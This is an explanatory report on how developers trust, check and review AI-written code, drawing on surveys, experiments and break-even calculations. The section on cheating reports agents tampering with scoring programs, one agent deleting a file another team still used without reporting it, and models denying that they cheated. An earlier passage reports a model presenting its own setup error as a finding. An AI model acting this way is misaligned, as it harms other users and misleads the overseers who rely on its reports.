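A fuller explanation of the reasoning behind a comment might show how far to rely on it when the wording doesn't. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested how such explanations affect trust and decisions. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 34 people who knew Python. About half were developers, and eight were students. Participants rated their experience with AI tools at 4.18 out of 5 on average.

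The participants reviewed nine real pull requests from a public collection of algorithms. For each one, they decided whether to accept the change and wrote down why. GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, had already reviewed the same changes. Each participant saw its advice in three forms, in random order, with an easy, a medium and a hard pull request for each form:

- **Recommendation only:** the assistant advised accepting or rejecting the change and gave no reason.
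- **Review comments:** it added a list of comments, about eight per pull request.
- **Full explanations:** it also highlighted the relevant code and, when the participant moved the mouse over it, explained how that code had led to the comment and affected the recommendation.

After each form, the participants rated seven statements about how confident they were in the system, how reliable it seemed and whether they liked using it. The average of these ratings was their trust score.

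| What the assistant showed | Average trust (out of 5) | Decisions that matched its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (66.67%) |
| Review comments | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89.22%) |
| Full explanations | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77.45%) |

People trusted the assistant most when it gave full explanations, but agreed with it most when it gave only review comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that a longer explanation makes the system seem more credible but gives people more to object to. The written reasons fit this idea, since every response that expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from the version with full explanations. One participant found the argument plausible, noticed that the recommendation seemed to contradict it, and went against the recommendation.

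The reversal could still be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, full explanations and review comments did not differ significantly in either trust (p = 0.28) or agreement (p = 0.06). Two other differences were significant: compared with a bare recommendation, full explanations produced more trust and review comments produced more agreement. A mistake in the program that assigned the pull requests also made some of them appear more often with one form of advice than with another, so part of any difference may come from the code in those pull requests.

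The results are a reason to be careful about using trust scores to predict behaviour. The full explanations scored highest on the trust questionnaire, but people followed the advice most often with the review comments. Gao and colleagues compared averages between the designs, so it is unclear whether the individuals who trusted a design more also agreed with it more.

Agreement isn't a perfect measure of reliance either, because people can reach the same conclusion on their own. When people saw only the AI's recommendation, two thirds of their decisions matched it, but nobody gave it as a reason.

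More agreement was also better in this experiment only because the advice always matched what the project had decided about each pull request. Every disagreement therefore counted as a mistake, and closer scrutiny could only do harm. If some recommendations had been wrong, some of the 23 disagreements with the full explanations might have been correct, and the 89% agreement with the review comments might have included decisions to follow bad advice.

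The explanations made people more confident in the assistant and more inclined to call it reliable. But ratings of how predictable its outputs were and how safe people felt relying on it for the right answers did not differ significantly between the three forms. Those two ratings come closest to measuring whether a developer could accept the next comment unread.

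## Why do people use every day what they insist on checking?

Deciding to use a language model is separate from deciding to accept its output unchecked. A model can save time on most tasks and still make too many errors for anyone to skip checking its output, so a developer can sensibly use it every day without trusting it very much.

Some developers have used language models daily and checked their output from the start. Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development*, interviewed 16 developers in 2023 who had adopted the models for daily work within months of ChatGPT's release. They valued the models for routine coding but reviewed the output by hand before adding it to their projects. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reported that agents ranked among developers'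 top tools for writing and testing code, but that developers still relied on manual checks to decide what reached customers. In DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, software engineers reported that AI made their work faster in all ten uses studied, and that verifying the output added work in all ten. The habit extends beyond software. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States, many of whom said they check what AI gives them, for example against other online sources.

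### Two decisions about one draft

Take a task that a developer can do by hand in 60 minutes. With a model, she spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 10 minutes checking the draft. If the draft is wrong, she needs another 40 minutes to redo the work, which is less than 60 because she now understands the problem better and can keep parts of the draft. If *p* is the probability that the draft is right, her expected time in minutes is:

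15 + (1 − *p*) × 40

If the model is right 80% of the time, that comes to 23 minutes on average, which saves her 37 minutes. She would save five minutes even if every draft were wrong, since 15 and 40 minutes add up to 55. If redoing the work took the full 60 minutes, the model would only have to be right more than 25% of the time to save her time on average.

Skipping the check would save her another 10 minutes, but errors would then get through. Suppose an undetected error costs 300 minutes more than one she catches immediately, because somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to her code and repair the damage. Skipping the check pays only if:

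(1 − *p*) × (loss from an undetected error) < verification cost

If a user needs 10 minutes to check a draft and would lose 300 minutes to a missed error, skipping the check saves her time on average only when *p*, the probability that the draft is correct, exceeds 96.7%. At that threshold, one draft in 30 is wrong, so she would spend 300 minutes on 30 checks to catch one error that would have lost her 300 minutes.

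| Drafts that are right | By hand | Model, with the check | Model, without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 min | 35 min | 175 min |
| 80% | 60 min | 23 min | 73 min |
| 90% | 60 min | 19 min | 39 min |
| 95% | 60 min | 17 min | 22 min |
| 99% | 60 min | 15 min | 8 min |

A developer can use a model every day because she checks its output. If the model is right 80% of the time, she can check everything and still finish in less than half the time the work takes by hand, whereas she would do better without the model if she never checked.

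### When trust matters and when it hardly does

The more harm an undetected error would do, the more reliable the model has to be before skipping the check is worthwhile. If an error wastes 3,000 minutes, more than a full working week, the model has to be right 99.7% of the time. If it wastes 30 minutes, as it might in a throwaway script, 66.7% is enough. A developer can therefore accept the script unread but review a change to the payment system line by line, while holding the same opinion of the model.

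People hardly need to trust a model's output when they can check it very quickly. If a one-minute test reveals any error, running it is worthwhile until the model is right 99.7% of the time. Beyond that point the test wastes at most a minute per draft, so a user can run it every time without knowing how reliable the model is. This may describe many of the 48% of Stack Overflow's respondents who trust output when they can easily verify it.

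The result changes when a check takes 50 minutes instead of 10. At 80% reliability, using the model takes 63 minutes on average with a check and 73 without, so she does better writing the code herself. If she believed the model was right 90% of the time, she would expect to need only 39 minutes without a check, and she would use it. Using the model unchecked and writing the code herself take the same time at about 84% reliability. Whether she uses the model now depends on how reliable she thinks it is, so distrust limits use mainly on tasks that are hard to check, such as writing code that runs several processes at once, where a fault may appear only once in thousands of runs.

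In a study of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners, 35% would not ship AI-generated code because they could not assess the risk. Flux, which sells an engineering platform, conducted the study, and LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported it.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, reaches the same conclusion about financial firms. A model is worth using, even if a person reviews everything, when checking the output takes much less effort than producing it, as when the model copies fixed details from a fund's documents into a form. It is not worth using when checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching it, as in work that depends on judgement.

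### Making output cheaper to check

Ahuja also measured how much of the output a person must review to keep the remaining errors at 1% or less, using six kinds of document work and four models. With plain output, the person had to review all of it, because nothing distinguished the doubtful items from the others. When the models also had to cite a source passage and state their confidence in each item, a reviewer who began with the least confident items could stop after 49%, and the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 cases. Having the model also reread its own work cut the share to 44%, but this took more than twice as long as plain output and kept errors within the limit in only 16 of 20 cases.

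The confidence ratings were less reliable for some tasks than others. When the models summarised real financial filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones, so a reviewer who relied on it to decide what to check would skip passages more or less at random.

The timing of a check also affects how long it takes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks along the way, while an agent shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Checking along the way cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. Each check took 38% less time because people had to consider only the latest steps, and the benefit was greatest when the agent went wrong early. The tasks took a few minutes, but a developer can do something similar by reading a coding agent's plan before it edits 20 files.

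### How long to keep checking

The calculation assumes that a check finds every error. If the 10-minute check catches only half of them, the expected time at 80% reliability rises from 23 to 53 minutes, which removes most of the benefit of using the model. The reliability above which it makes sense to skip the check also falls, from 96.7% to 93.3%, because the check catches fewer errors. A developer who knows that she misses a lot therefore has less reason to check or to use the model at all.

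*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that can last any length of time. If a draft contains a fault, the probability of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each further minute of checking therefore adds less than the one before. In the paper's example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. Checking is then worthwhile if the model's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time is 5 × ln(error rate/0.85%) minutes, which is about 16 minutes for a draft from a model that is wrong 20% of the time and about 4 minutes if the model is wrong 2% of the time.

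Someone who follows this rule lets the same share of faulty drafts through in both cases, 0.85%. She spends less time checking the better model's drafts, and the extra errors she misses cancel out its higher accuracy. Better models would make her faster, but her finished work would contain just as many faults until the model's error rate fell below 0.85%. The exact result depends on the formula for finding faults, and Lijo shows that under other assumptions it holds only roughly or not at all.

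Underestimating a model's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, a user who believes it is wrong only 2% of the time spends about 12 minutes less per task, but the extra faults leave her 33.5 minutes worse off overall. Someone who overestimates a model's error rate by the same factor of ten loses only 7 minutes to needless checking. People who are unsure how reliable a model is therefore lose less time by being somewhat too cautious than by trusting it too much.

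A user would also have to check many drafts to show that checking is unnecessary. Lijo calculates that a user would need 352 checked drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. For the developer with the 96.7% threshold, the same method gives 89 drafts. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would produce 89 correct drafts in a row only 41% of the time.

### What the calculation leaves out

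People get tired, and the formulas don't account for this. If a model is right 98% of the time and the stakes still justify a check, a reviewer reads 49 sound drafts for every faulty one, and she may not read the fiftieth as carefully as the first.

The 60 minutes leave out the errors in code that people write themselves, so the comparison is somewhat biased against the model. An average loss can also hide a rare disaster. If one leaked customer database could bankrupt a company, the company would be unwise to measure that risk in minutes. People also use models for reasons other than speed. The people Tabarsi and colleagues interviewed found models most helpful for the tasks they liked least, and also used them to learn.

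The most important omission may be who loses the time. A developer who skips a check saves her own 10 minutes, while the 300-minute loss may fall on a colleague or a customer. If she considers only her own time, skipping is then always the better choice. Simon Willison, a well-known programmer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), complains about junior engineers who hand colleagues huge, untested pull requests and leave the checking to code review.

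### How 239 reviewers treat AI-written pull requests

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers how they deal with AI-written pull requests. They found participants through projects known to have such pull requests, other established open-source projects and LinkedIn. The final sample was 239 people from 31 countries. More than half had over seven years of software development experience, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matched questions, first about pull requests written by people and then about those written mainly by AI.

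Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted them equally and 10.9% trusted them more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code, while 27.6% required about the same amount. Extensive exposure to AI-written pull requests barely narrowed the gap in trust.

| What reviewers reported | Written by people | Written by AI |
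|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Usually approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they cannot resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
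| Pause the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

When a person had written the code, much of the respondents' trust came from knowing that person. The author's track record influenced 77.9% of respondents, and 72.5% considered how well the author knew that part of the code. For AI-written code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. They also paid more attention to the size of the change than they did with human-written code.

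A reviewer who knows the author can estimate from past work how often the code is right, and can check it with little effort by asking the author a question. Both help less when an AI wrote the code. Of the respondents, 70.9% would ask a human author to clarify complicated logic, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. One respondent said "there's no author intent to appeal to". About a fifth said they rewrite part of the logic themselves to verify AI-written code, compared with 11.1% for human-written code. Rewriting it can take nearly as long as doing the work by hand.

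Reviewers chose different checks for AI-written code than for human-written code, but did not list more of them. More reviewers ran or inspected the tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-written code), even though fewer accepted tests as sufficient grounds for approval. These answers are consistent because a test can contain the same error as the code. A model that wrongly rounds yen to two decimal places may also write a test that checks for two decimal places.

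Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what makes AI-written pull requests harder to approve, 158 described them as harder. Missing project context was the most common reason (40.5% of the 158), followed by unclear intent (29.7%), gaps in ownership or communication (29.7%), and code that looked plausible but was wrong (29.1%). The question invited respondents to name difficulties, so the count of 158 is not a reliable measure of how many reviewers struggle.

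These results are all self-reported, and people may not check as they say they do. The order of the questions probably enlarged the differences, since everyone rated human-written code first and then answered the same question about AI on the same page. Respondents may also have pictured a small repair by a trusted colleague in one case and a large change by a stranger in the other. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which labelling a code revision as human or AI work had no statistically clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted it. The distrust in the survey may therefore have less to do with the AI label than with what usually comes with it, such as larger changes and an author who can't explain them.

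### Someone has to answer for the code

Most technical reasons for pausing a review were about as common for AI-written code as for human-written code. Missing or weak tests, for example, led 46.9% of reviewers to pause when an AI had written the code and 47.7% when a person had. The exception was unclear ownership, which was twice as common a reason for AI-written code. This suggests that people do some of their checking because of responsibility, regardless of the error rate.

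A language model faces no consequences when its code gives customers the wrong refunds. The person who approved the code has to explain that decision, and "the AI wrote it" explains very little. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), survey respondents expected more automation but still insisted on human oversight, and some mentioned legal exposure. A few also expected to have to review the AI's reviews.

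Several prominent programmers hold themselves to this standard. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, reviews every line and says that the AI doesn't own the code. Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works, and Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, insists on a thorough manual review before release. But not everyone who feels responsible for code reads it. The same study quotes another developer who watches the agent's output go by, looks at key parts and admits that "most code I don't read".

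It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a case in which an AI reviewer writes a confident but misleading security report, and a developer approves it without checking it thoroughly. If attackers later break in, the fault could lie with the developer, the team that set up the reviewer or the company that built the model. The paper proposes permanent logs and mandatory approvals that tie each AI decision to the person who authorised it.

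Such a record identifies someone to blame, but that person may have understood nothing. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem to have recognised the difference. Asked what would help them review efficiently, about 13% wanted a named person to maintain the code, whether a human or an AI wrote it. For human-written code, 16.3% wanted a statement from the submitter such as "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 33.9% for AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) similarly concludes that the main issue is whether reviewers can see that a person has understood and tested a contribution and will answer for it, and that AI authorship matters less.

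Responsibility and reliability are hard to separate completely. Code that somebody can explain is probably correct more often, so a reviewer who asks for an owner may be looking for a sign of quality. The survey results are consistent with both motives.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

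### Would better models remove this cause?

Better models would make fewer errors, but someone would still be responsible for those that remained. Whether that person must also read the code depends on what others accept as a good defence. Developers are already responsible for programs they build with a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a chip, and hardly any of them read those instructions. If a fault in a standard compiler causes damage, few people would blame the developer for using it.

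Developers could come to trust a language model in the same way on tasks where it has a long record of success. A developer would still be responsible, but she could meet that responsibility by choosing a suitable model and testing the result. But that record takes time to build, and part of it may not apply to a new version of the model.

The comparison with compilers has a limit. A compiler follows a detailed specification, so experts can usually tell whether its output is correct. A shop's request to "let customers change their delivery address" leaves much open, including what should happen when the parcel is already on its way. A model that never made a programming error could still choose something the shop doesn't want. Someone with authority over the shop has to know about that choice and either make it or accept the model's.

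If vendors paid for the damage their models cause, customers would lose less from an undetected error, and it would make sense to skip the check at a lower level of reliability. But payment can't undo some harms, such as a leak of medical records. As models improve, people will probably read less code line by line well before they can do without someone who understands what the code is supposed to do and can defend the decision to use it.

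### More code than people can check

The amount of code that needs checking is growing. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, AI writes 65% of committed code (code saved to a project's history), up from 42% in the previous edition, and 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. The amount of AI-written code would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 if developers still wrote as much by hand as before, and by less if AI mostly replaced handwritten code. In the previous edition, 38% of developers said that reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing colleagues' code.

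Sonar sells tools that verify code, so it benefits if companies believe they have a verification problem. It also promotes the finding that users of its own product report better results. The survey Kerner describes has a similar sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. Rahman and colleagues, whose funding came from Canadian public research programmes, provide some independent evidence that the problem exists, though not for Sonar's figure of 76%. Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written pull requests harder to approve, 26.6% mentioned their size or volume.

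A shortage of time changes the decision to skip a check. If the developer from the first example receives ten drafts a day, each with an 80% chance of being right, and has an hour for checking, she can check six. Merging the other four unread saves 40 minutes but causes an expected loss of 240 minutes, so she should leave them for later or not request them at all, though a deadline may prevent that.

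Another response is to let AI do the checking. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. This takes little human time, but an agent that misunderstood the request when writing the code may misunderstand it again when reviewing it. If the developer merges the remaining four drafts because the agent approved them and the day is over, she relies on the model more than before, even if she doesn't trust it more.

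## Is the distrust justified, and do users act on it?

Distrust of language models is justified for some kinds of work and out of date for others. The best models of late 2026 match skilled people on many tasks that a program can score, but not on tasks that call for judgement. Users act on their distrust less consistently than their survey answers suggest. Many say they trust AI-written code less, but in two experiments an AI label had no clear effect on how people judged code. In one of these experiments, complicated code made developers more likely to accept a mistake.

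### No model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research. It grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

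A score of 82% means that the outputs met 82% of the grading criteria on average, not that 82% of the outputs were ready to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that the leading models scored 65% in an earlier round, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusions would have had little reason to suspect a setup error.

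The complete failure is partly a result of how Epoch chooses its tasks, since removing tasks that models can do leaves mostly tasks they fail. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The results are similar for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's work with a paid professional's on real projects, ranging from architecture and animation to web applications. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. That is fast progress, but the best agent still did worse on about five projects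 in six.

These results make the caution in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey look reasonable. Most respondents chose one of the conditional answers, which suit a system that produces useful but flawed drafts. The trust of the 6.6% who relied on AI for many tasks, including important decisions, is harder to justify, unless models handle their kind of decision unusually well.

### Models do best where a program can score the result

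Blanket distrust is also hard to defend. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimisation tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

METR summarises progress as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Because a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, a 27-hour horizon is a good reason to let it try a 27-hour task if a test will show whether it succeeded, but not to accept its work unread.

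METR's staff also gave models tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and so works best where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and coding.

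Tasks that a program can score are often easy for users to check too. People who trust AI only when they can easily verify its output may therefore check most carefully where the model is already most reliable. This habit helps them less with a research plan or a software design, where the model is weaker and checking takes longer.

The remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder for users to learn to spot. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the new model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. A user who has learned to check for invented references might find none in a report and wrongly conclude that its argument is sound.

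### Some models cheat almost 80 times as often as others

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

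The table shows seven of the models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from an account on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
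| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The models differ so much that one general level of trust in "AI" is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. A developer who uses GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash equally often and averages her experience would expect cheating in about 32% of runs, which is 40 times the first model's rate and half the second's. People have to give this kind of average when they answer survey questions about "AI tools". Trust in a company is not much more precise, since cheating rates for the three Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

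The more honest model can also be the less capable one. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than Claude Fable 5.2 but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's tasks. Which model is more capable also depends on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A developer who chose between them by the overall index would therefore have chosen the one that scored lower on software engineering.

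Gray Swan's rates do not apply directly to everyday work, where an agent may have more or fewer chances to cheat than in the 25 scenarios. Chance could explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for checking its work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The finding that all five cheated is consistent with Gray Swan's low rates, because a model that cheats in only one of a hundred runs still counts as having cheated.

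### What people say about checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with language models such as ChatGPT. Just over a third used them daily. About two thirds of the users had noticed a hallucination. 49% said such experiences had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust.

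One participant trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. The model is no less accurate when more is at stake, so this person's trust seems to reflect both how often the model is right and how often it needs to be right.

Another participant learned about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire and immediately lost trust, "especially because I had a lot of texts summarized". This person had probably accepted at least some of those summaries without comparing them with the originals. It is tempting to skip that comparison, because a thorough check requires reading the full text, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Other people felt safer asking the model to shorten texts they had written themselves, because they would notice a change of meaning.

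Ryser and colleagues also cite two larger surveys that suggest many people check very little. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In a survey by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI gave them. Ryser and colleagues first say that the 66% "rely on" unchecked output and later that they "trust" it, which is a different claim. It is also unclear from the 66% figure how often each person skipped the check or how much depended on the result.

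Developers have more ways to check a model's output than most employees do, including tests and colleagues. Their own reports, including Rahman and colleagues' survey of reviewers, suggest that they use these checks. But developers can exaggerate how much they check, because approving code unread is bad work and they may not want to admit it.

### Pull requests that nobody commented on

Project histories record some of what reviewers did. Rahman and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that many pull requests by coding agents receive no human review, and that people often guide or supervise the agent instead of independently inspecting what it submits. This seems to clearly contradict the strict standards reviewers describe in surveys.

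The records don't clearly show whether people checked the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compares reviews of agent-written and human-written pull requests on GitHub, counts a pull request without comments as not reviewed, but a reviewer may have read every line and approved it without comment. The study also doesn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes, or for each project's rules. A one-line update to a version number, for example, may need no comment whoever wrote it. A developer who watched an agent work may also have inspected its code before the pull request existed.

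However, Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers question some agent-written changes at length and let others through with no recorded discussion. We can't tell from the comment counts whether reviewers question the right changes.

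### The AI label matters less than the code

When people compare AI-generated and human code directly, they report a clear preference for human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed the project's automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated change lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. The study describes these differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

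However, Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which an AI label had no statistically supported effect on whether 385 developers accepted a proposed revision. The researchers also varied the complexity of the code, and developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Each developer in that experiment saw only one kind of label, so nobody compared a human's code with an AI's. This may explain much of the difference from the surveys, in which people rated both and could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. The experiment found no clear effect, which doesn't prove that the label has none. But if reviewers consistently held AI-written code to a much stricter standard, an experiment with 385 people would have had a good chance of detecting it.

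*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reached a similar result with a different design. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The review page showed the author's job title, either junior ("Level 1") or very senior ("Principal"), and whether the author had used AI. The job title biased the ratings, but the statement about AI did not. However, saying that a named person "used AI" is a weaker signal than saying that an AI wrote the code, because a person still appears to be responsible for it.

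Older and smaller studies did find effects. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the author appeared to be a machine, though the machine was a repair tool that predates language models. In another, 28 students checked and repaired generated code, and those who knew it came from a language model put more effort into some of their checks and did better. A label might therefore make people check code more carefully even when it doesn't change how often they accept it.

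The complexity result is more worrying for anyone who relies on review. A developer who can't fully follow a revision may miss a fault, or suspect one but be unable to point to it. Either way, she is more likely to approve a mistake in the code where she is least able to find it later. Reviewers who find AI-written pull requests hard to approve say the requests are often large, so mistakes in them can get through this way even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote them.

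Presentation can influence people too. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a programming problem, with or without explanatory comments, and measured how closely the code they handed in resembled the AI's. Although comments don't change what a program does, they significantly affected how much of the code people adopted, whatever their expertise.

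### Developers misjudged their own speed

Trust that comes from daily use is only as reliable as what people learn from that use. The best-known test of such learning measured speed and is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 40%.

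The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had shortened the work by 20%, when it had actually lengthened it by 19%.

The tools have changed a great deal since then, and the result probably has too. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that its data gave an unreliable signal (METR, 2026). More and more developers had declined to take part because they did not want to do even half of their tasks without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who declined.

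A study can underestimate the average time AI saves if developers who benefit from it refuse to take part. Suppose AI saves 50 of 100 developers 30% of their time and saves the other 50 none, for an average of 15%. If 30 of those who benefit refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 70 is only about 9%.

METR thinks developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Some posts presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, a reading that *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rejects. The refusals also show strong reliance on the tools, at a time when many developers said in surveys that they did not trust the output.

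A later analysis of the same data suggests that developers may have been partly right about which tasks suited AI, even if they misjudged the overall benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup over all tasks, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. They made these predictions before learning whether they could use AI on the task. The keenest users were missing from the data, which weakens these estimates too.

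Users can learn from experience whether a model is right more easily than whether it saves them time. A developer whose code fails a test finds out that it was wrong, but she never sees how long the same task would have taken her without AI. The 2025 trial shows that people can use AI for months and stay confident in a mistaken belief when their work provides no comparison, but it doesn't show that they are equally bad at judging how often a model is right.

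The same problem affects judgements about quality when faults stay hidden. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. A security hole rarely causes an error message, so participants could finish the task without noticing their mistake. Khati and colleagues also reviewed research reporting that developers often failed to recognise insecure suggestions from tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT.

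### How one person can trust too much and too little

A developer can trust a model too much on one task and too little on another even if she judges its overall accuracy correctly. Suppose two thirds of her requests are for small functions, which the model gets right 99.5% of the time, and one third are for complicated changes, which it gets right 70% of the time. She has noticed that the model is right about 90% of the time overall, so she expects every answer to have a 90% chance of being right.

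As in the earlier example, writing a prompt takes her 5 minutes, redoing a wrong draft takes 40, and a mistake she misses adds another 300. She can check a small function in 2 minutes by running a test, but a complicated change takes 50 minutes to check and 60 to write by hand.

| | Small function | Complicated change |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts she expects to be right | 90% | 90% |
| Drafts that are right | 99.5% | 70% |
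| Time she expects with a check | 11 min | 59 min |
| Time she expects without a check | 39 min | 39 min |
| Her decision | Check | Don't check |
| Actual average time with a check | 7.2 min | 67 min |
| Actual average time without a check | 6.7 min | 107 min |

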